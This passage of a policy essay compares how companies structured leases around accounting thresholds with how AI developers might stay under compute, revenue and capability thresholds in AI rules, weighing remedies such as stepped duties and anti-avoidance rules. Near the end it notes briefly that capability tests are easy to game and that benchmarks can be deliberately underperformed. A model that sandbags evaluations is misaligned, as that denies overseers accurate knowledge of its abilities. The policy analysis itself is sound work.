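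METR had much more access for a second project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic had said in August that AI made this research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Anthropic's best task-based tests were no longer informative because the models did too well on them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

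This disagreement looks more like scientific uncertainty than structuring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Readers cannot judge this for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

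## Which accounting remedies carry over to AI rules

A company benefits from structuring around a threshold when the burden it avoids is greater than the cost of altering the project plus any expected penalty. The three lease cases and four AI cases differ widely in these respects, in how much outsiders can see, and in how fast the rule-maker responds.

| Case | Burden above the line | Cost of getting below it | Substance lost | What outsiders can see | Speed of revision |
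| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 lease tests | Whole debt on the balance sheet | Almost nothing | Almost none | Footnotes without asset values or discount rates | Small amendments within months, replacement after 40 years |
| 3 per cent outside equity | Landlord's assets and loans on the balance sheet | Fees and a small outside investor | Almost none | Very little | 13 years |
| 2016 lease standards | Liability for later years of rent | A short term and a guarantee | Some | Footnotes and the auditor's report | Research project after ten years |
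| Chip export limits | Licence, usually refused | A redesign and wasted silicon | Little (H800) to a lot (H20) | Published specifications | 12 to 18 months |
| EU's 10^25 operations | Testing, security and reporting | Very low near the line, high far above it | The same | Self-reported estimates | No change since 2023 |
| US states' 10^26 operations and $500 million | Published framework, reports and fines | The same for compute, low for delaying revenue | The same for compute, none for revenue | Self-reported estimates | Yearly advice to legislatures |
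| Company capability thresholds | Safeguards and delays | Low, since the company chooses the tests | Often none | Redacted reports | Months |

### Where structuring is likely

Leases were the easiest to structure. Even if a contract started well above 90 per cent, the lessee could adjust its term, guarantee or discount rate. An AI developer can also trim a training run by 1 per cent at almost no cost, but that helps only if the run was already very close to the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of how a model's prediction error changes with compute gives a rough idea of what larger cuts cost:

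error after the cut / error as planned = (compute used / compute planned)^−0.15.

Cutting a planned run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations to 9.5 × 10^24 raises the error by 1.5 per cent, less than the 2 per cent difference they wanted to see before concluding that a model had improved. Cutting a run of 4 × 10^25 to the same size raises it by 24 per cent, and cutting a run of 10^27 roughly doubles it. By their 2 per cent standard, only developers planning runs of less than about 1.14 × 10^25 can cut them to 10^25 without a noticeable loss. If 30 models a year fall between 10^25 and 10^26, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, fewer than two would be below 1.14 × 10^25.

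Training less to stay under a threshold is therefore a minor problem. Structuring is more likely where a developer can keep nearly the same model. It can choose a low compute estimate within the EU's 30 per cent margin, distil a small model from a large one it keeps in-house, or delay some sales until January to stay under a revenue threshold. These methods resemble a lessee's choice of discount rate.

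Chips fall in between. Nvidia cut some of the H100's data-transfer speed to make the H800, but 85 per cent of its processing performance to make the H20. Company capability thresholds look the most exposed to structuring, because the company picks the tests and writes the rule. But Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the higher rating in all three episodes described earlier, and the one serious dispute was over which safeguards the rating required.

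### Removing the line or cutting its reward

The most successful accounting reforms left companies with little or nothing to gain from structuring. FASB abolished the pooling method for mergers, and under the 2016 lease standards a lessee that lowers its rent records only a slightly smaller liability.

Lawmakers could also remove the threshold from AI rules by giving every developer the same duties. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* objects that this would require thousands of tests on models that foreseeably pose no serious danger, and that the cost would ruin many start-ups. The comparison with leases supports this objection. A lessee already knew what it had to pay, so recording every lease took fairly little extra work, whereas each test of a model for dangerous abilities is expensive. Removing the threshold is practical for cheap duties such as documentation and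 incident reports, but not for full evaluations.

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, would drop compute thresholds for a different reason: small models can also do harm in sensitive settings. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. They think rules against discrimination, for example, should apply to particular uses such as hiring. But a rule about uses takes effect too late to prevent someone from stealing a model before its release.

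Courts could also make it less rewarding to stay below a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a judge in a negligence case might treat training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen the harm. A developer that stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 operations would avoid a statute's reporting duties but could still be liable for negligence. Fear of lawsuits may have made finance chiefs more cautious under vague accounting standards, but it would do less to restrain a developer whose model could cause more damage than the company could pay for.

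### Duties that rise in steps

Dye and colleagues preferred accounting standards under which a small change in a contract causes only a small change in the accounts. Safety duties are harder to vary continuously, but lawmakers can introduce them in stages. There is little accounting evidence on how well this works, because the lease rules went straight from all-or-nothing treatment to recording nearly everything.

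The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies shows how a lower threshold can do little to weaken the incentive to stay below a higher one. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations. The Treasury prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. A ban is a much greater burden than a notice, so a Chinese developer that wants American money has almost as much reason to stay below 10^25 as it would without the lower threshold.

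Replacing a single threshold with several steps reduces structuring most when each step adds a similar burden. That is hard to arrange when one duty, such as protecting a model against theft by a foreign government, costs far more than all the others. Steps also impose duties on smaller developers that would be exempt under a single high threshold.

### A stated objective beside the number

FASB stated the principle behind its 1976 lease standard, but put it in an appendix, and companies and auditors followed the percentages. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a similar case in US copyright law. In 1992, Congress passed a law to collect royalties on digital recording equipment and limit repeated copying, but its definition of a digital music recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Record companies later sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player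 that copied music from hard drives. The court followed the text, even though it acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", and the law was obsolete within six years.

The article recommends stating a rule's purpose in the rule itself, along with an instruction to interpret every provision in light of that purpose. Even judges who normally stick to the literal text would then have to consider it. The article concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work.

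In AI law, a purpose clause would help most in deciding what counts towards a compute total. If the stated aim is to cover models with dangerous abilities, a court could more easily include the operations used to generate synthetic data that a developer published just to stay below the threshold. But the clause would not bring in a model that actually took 9.5 × 10^24 operations, because no reading of "greater than 10^25" includes it.

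### Presumptions with power to designate

Keeping equity above the 10 per cent in FASB's presumption did not automatically protect a company. Similarly, the EU can designate AI models that fall below its threshold of 10^25 operations.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on a model trained on protein data. ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper argues that the model's other properties could justify designation. A compute threshold is likely to miss models like ESM3 because biological models generally need much less compute than language models.

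Designating a model takes work, however. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of the Act's criteria for designation concerns compute. It also argues that the Commission must show both that the model has high-impact capabilities and that it poses systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. To use the power, officials therefore need to know about models below the threshold and have time to build a case. If they rarely use it, developers will treat the threshold as a safe harbour.

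### One developer under three rules

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations and considers cutting it to 9.5 × 10^24. The cut would raise the model's error by about 2 per cent and cost $2 million in profit. The full set of duties would cost $5 million, spread evenly over the model's two years on the market. (All the money figures are invented.)

| Rule | Duties at 9.5 × 10^24 | Duties at 1.1 × 10^25 | Saved by the cut | Does the cut pay? |
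| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single line at 10^25 | None | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | Yes |
| Three equal steps, the last at 10^25 | $3.3 million | $5.0 million | $1.7 million | No |
| Presumption, 50 per cent chance of designation after six months | $1.9 million (expected) | $5.0 million | $3.1 million | Yes |
| Presumption, harmless model that wins its rebuttal after six months | None | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | No |

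The steps reduce the incentive to stay just below the threshold, because a developer there still bears two-thirds of the duties. A developer planning 1.01 × 10^25 operations would still trim its run, since it would lose almost nothing by doing so, but it would avoid only a third of the burden. The disadvantage is that a company that always wanted a model of 9.5 × 10^24 operations now pays $3.3 million instead of nothing.

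Whether designation deters the cut depends on how likely it is. If q is the probability of designation after six months,

saving from the cut = $5 million × (1 − 0.75q).

This exceeds $2 million unless q is at least 80 per cent. If designation made the developer pay for the duties it had missed since release, 60 per cent would be enough.

The right to rebut the presumption helps more in this example. A developer that expects to show within six months that its model is harmless has little reason to shrink it. But if most of the costs come early, as they might with testing before release, a successful rebuttal after six months saves less, and shrinking the model may still be worthwhile.

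### Counting linked projects together

The trades in Enron's prepays looked ordinary individually but like a loan when combined. FASB lists signs that several deals are really one, and this list has counterparts in the EU's rule on counting a model's later training and the US rule on linked data centres.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that research on compute and performance described only that phase, that later training usually added very little compute, and that developers fine-tune models too often to remeasure the total each time. The second argument has weakened as later training has grown. If regulators ignored later training now, developers could shift training out of pre-training so that it would not count.

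Regulators can count linked projects together only if someone can see all the parts. Cloud companies can measure how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how Biden's executive order also set reporting requirements for cloud companies that hosted very fast clusters. One of the limits was 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, but a developer could have reached the same total in about four months on a cluster a tenth as fast, which was below the speed limit. Developers that own their data centres have no cloud company to report on them.

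### Anti-avoidance rules

An anti-avoidance rule lets an authority disregard the form of an arrangement whose main purpose was to escape a threshold. US tax law already did this with synthetic leases, treating the user of the building as its owner. Financial auditors found it harder to disregard form, and usually accepted deals that clients had structured around a precise standard.

An AI version of accounting's substance-over-form principle would suit cases where the form changes but the model stays nearly the same, such as two companies splitting one training run between them. It would not suit a developer that actually trains a smaller model, because that model is less capable and so the form matches the substance.

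The authority also has to prove the purpose, which is difficult because compute costs money and a developer can usually give a business reason for using less. The 2026 chip rule deals with this by making the exporter explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to explain any late cut that took a planned training run below the threshold. Developers could avoid this by planning for 9.5 × 10^24 operations from the start, but they would then have to choose that limit before knowing how well the training was going.

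### Several measures at once

The four tests in the 1976 lease standard did not prevent structuring, because each was easy to avoid. Adding measures helps more if avoiding one makes another harder to avoid. The American limit on performance density worked this way, since Nvidia had to use a large piece of silicon to sell a slow chip.

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones. User numbers are hard to structure around because a company has to turn away customers to reduce them. The EU already uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users for its rules on very large online platforms. But nobody knows how many users a model will have until it is released.

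Another possible measure is the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* found that none of the regimes it compared bases a duty on this measure. A combined rule could cover a model if either its training compute or its compute per answer was unusually high, but each added measure makes the rule harder to follow.

### Scheduled updating

FASB amended its lease standard repeatedly without stopping the structuring, and US officials had similar trouble with limits on computer exports. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how in 1991 they restricted exports of computers capable of more than 195 million operations a second. They raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion, doubling it about once a year on average. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on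 a single machine could have worked. Officials needed a different measure rather than a higher number, but the government kept the old measure until 2006.

A law that requires regular reviews could catch such problems sooner, though according to the article, agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators check at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs changing. Cheaper computing makes it even harder to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, because it brings in more small developers, which is a reason to raise it.

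Updating the threshold may do little to reduce structuring. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned from experience which strategies worked. With a clear, fixed rule, 41.1 per cent of firms ended up just inside the limit. When the regulator adjusted the limit and its audits in response to harm and clustering, the figure was 40.9 per cent. It fell to 38.0 per cent when the regulator also varied its audits at random and intervened after signs of harm, with no increase in expected audits.

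The firms were imaginary and He chose their costs, so the percentages are not predictions for AI companies. The result does fit the history of chip exports, in which Nvidia designed a new chip for each new limit. Most of the reduction in harm came from intervening after signs of harm appeared. An AI regulator could copy that by imposing more duties on a developer that reports a serious incident, however much compute it used for training. This would help with frequent, moderate harms but would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

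### Disclosure from those just below

Footnotes about leases let researchers measure how companies responded to the 1976 standard, and helped lenders and rating agencies adjust for the missing debts.

An AI regulator could require anyone who trains a model with more than half the threshold to file a short report with the total number of operations, how it was estimated, and a dated training plan. If 30 models a year fall between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, about nine would be above 5 × 10^24. Nine reports a year would be little work for anyone, and would give officials models to consider for designation and, over several years, some evidence of whether totals cluster just below 10^25.

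A developer could also aim below the reporting threshold, but would only avoid filing a form. False figures are a greater danger, as with the French headcounts, so regulators would need to check them against a second record, such as a cloud company's bills.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want the burden of a duty to match the quality of the measure that triggers it. They would therefore use training compute, a crude measure of risk, only as a first filter to determine which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. The test results, which measure risk more directly, would determine which safeguards a model needs. A developer might have to take some precautions, such as protecting the model against theft, as soon as it crossed the compute threshold, but could drop them if the model proved safe. Transformer makes a similar case for two stages and would raise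 the threshold if a new generation of models turned out to be harmless.

Lease accounting supports the argument for a light first stage. Under the 1976 standard, whether a company reported the whole lease debt depended on one crude number, so trimming the rent was valuable. If crossing 10^25 operations meant only sending a notice and running some tests, developers would have less to gain by staying below. The EU's threshold also requires them to reduce risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler thought the EU's code of practice could make the required measures depend on test results.

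The second stage is more vulnerable. They acknowledge that capability tests are difficult to run, easy to game and hard for outsiders to verify, and in 2024 they saw "no mature third-party ecosystem" for checking them. A filter reduces the incentive to structure around compute but creates one to structure around the tests, which may be easier.

Accounting had an established audit profession, with legal liability and decades of precedent, but auditors allowed most attempts to manage earnings under imprecise standards. AI has no comparable profession, and outside reviewers such as METR depend on developers for access. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute can partly make up for this because they design their own tests and do not depend on developers for income.

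### Bright lines with better measures

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue in the online digest of Harvard's law and technology journal that AI rules should keep bright lines but use better measures than training compute. They think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. They object to compute because new designs keep reducing the amount a capable model needs. They cite, for example, Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

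They also warn that compute thresholds may lead developers to favour designs that need less compute just to avoid regulation, or to stop training at the threshold and release models more prone to errors and bias. Developers just above the threshold would probably lose little quality by cutting compute to get under it, since the cut raises the error by 1 or 2 per cent. Developers further above it would damage their models more by cutting that far, but they also have more to lose.

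The accounting evidence gives limited support to the proposal for better measures. Better measures can make structuring more expensive, as the 2023 chip limits did, but Nvidia still designed the H20 to fall just below those limits. FASB's 90 per cent test was also more accurate than the draft test it replaced, yet companies structured leases around it for 40 years. As long as the full burden begins at a single number, companies benefit from staying below it, even when the measure is better.

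Choosing which measure to use is harder. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention benchmarks, revenue, users and parameters as other ways to classify models, but do not choose one. Developers can deliberately do badly on benchmarks or easily change the number of parameters. Revenue and user numbers are harder to reduce, but they are poor measures of what a new model can do. Compute is also flawed, but a developer can estimate it before training, and reducing it by much usually makes the model worse.

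Their concern about uncertainty is reasonable for small companies but less convincing for the largest developers, which can afford advice and could ask a regulator about doubtful cases. Agoglia and colleagues' experiments with chief financial officers also showed that vague wording doesn't always make decisions less predictable.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad requirements, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and making them more specific as best practices emerge. It warns that companies may try to "game the rules" if the rules are detailed, and cites Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests. In the meantime, regulators and independent reviewers would have to watch developers closely, and governments would urgently need to hire experts.

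Their case rests on seven assumptions. Risks are poorly understood, and many safety practices are new. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their interests differ from the public's. Regulators lack expertise and information, but they can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Frontier developers are rich enough to cope with uncertainty. The authors accept that a more rule-based approach may be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

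Lease accounting followed the same sequence, moving from a broad principle in 1949 to percentage tests in the 1970s. The principle had little effect without enforcement, so the early, principle-based stage that Schuett and colleagues recommend depends on the oversight they also recommend.

US nuclear regulation went the other way, starting with detailed rules and moving towards principles from the 1990s. The rules had proved burdensome and had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident. Unlike AI regulators, nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry, which Schuett and colleagues attribute to the military having developed the technology.

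The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can easily judge a company's practices. AI regulators will probably find it as hard to prove a developer wrong as auditors did with their clients because, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify it.

Schuett and colleagues offer a partial answer in which developers would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Officials would then have more information than most auditors had, and the burden of proof would be on the developer.

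Consistent precedents would also help, as they did for the auditors in Salterio and Koonce's study. AI regulators have few cases to draw on, since the EU's enforcement powers date only from August 2026. They could build precedents by publishing their decisions and reasons, including when they accept a developer's argument. But if developers or regulators keep most of the evidence secret, as Anthropic did with much of what METR found most informative, other companies will learn little from each decision.

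Schuett and colleagues would already write some requirements as rules, such as the categories of information developers must report. The accounting evidence fits this approach well. A duty to report a figure is easy to check once there is a second record, and companies have little to gain by structuring around it. Deciding what counts as an adequate safeguard still takes judgement.

AI requirements are expected to become more specific as knowledge improves, but pressure from companies may make them specific sooner. Questions from companies and auditors helped make US accounting rules longer and more detailed. If AI developers ask as many questions, regulators may have to give them fixed tests before anyone knows which tests are worth using.
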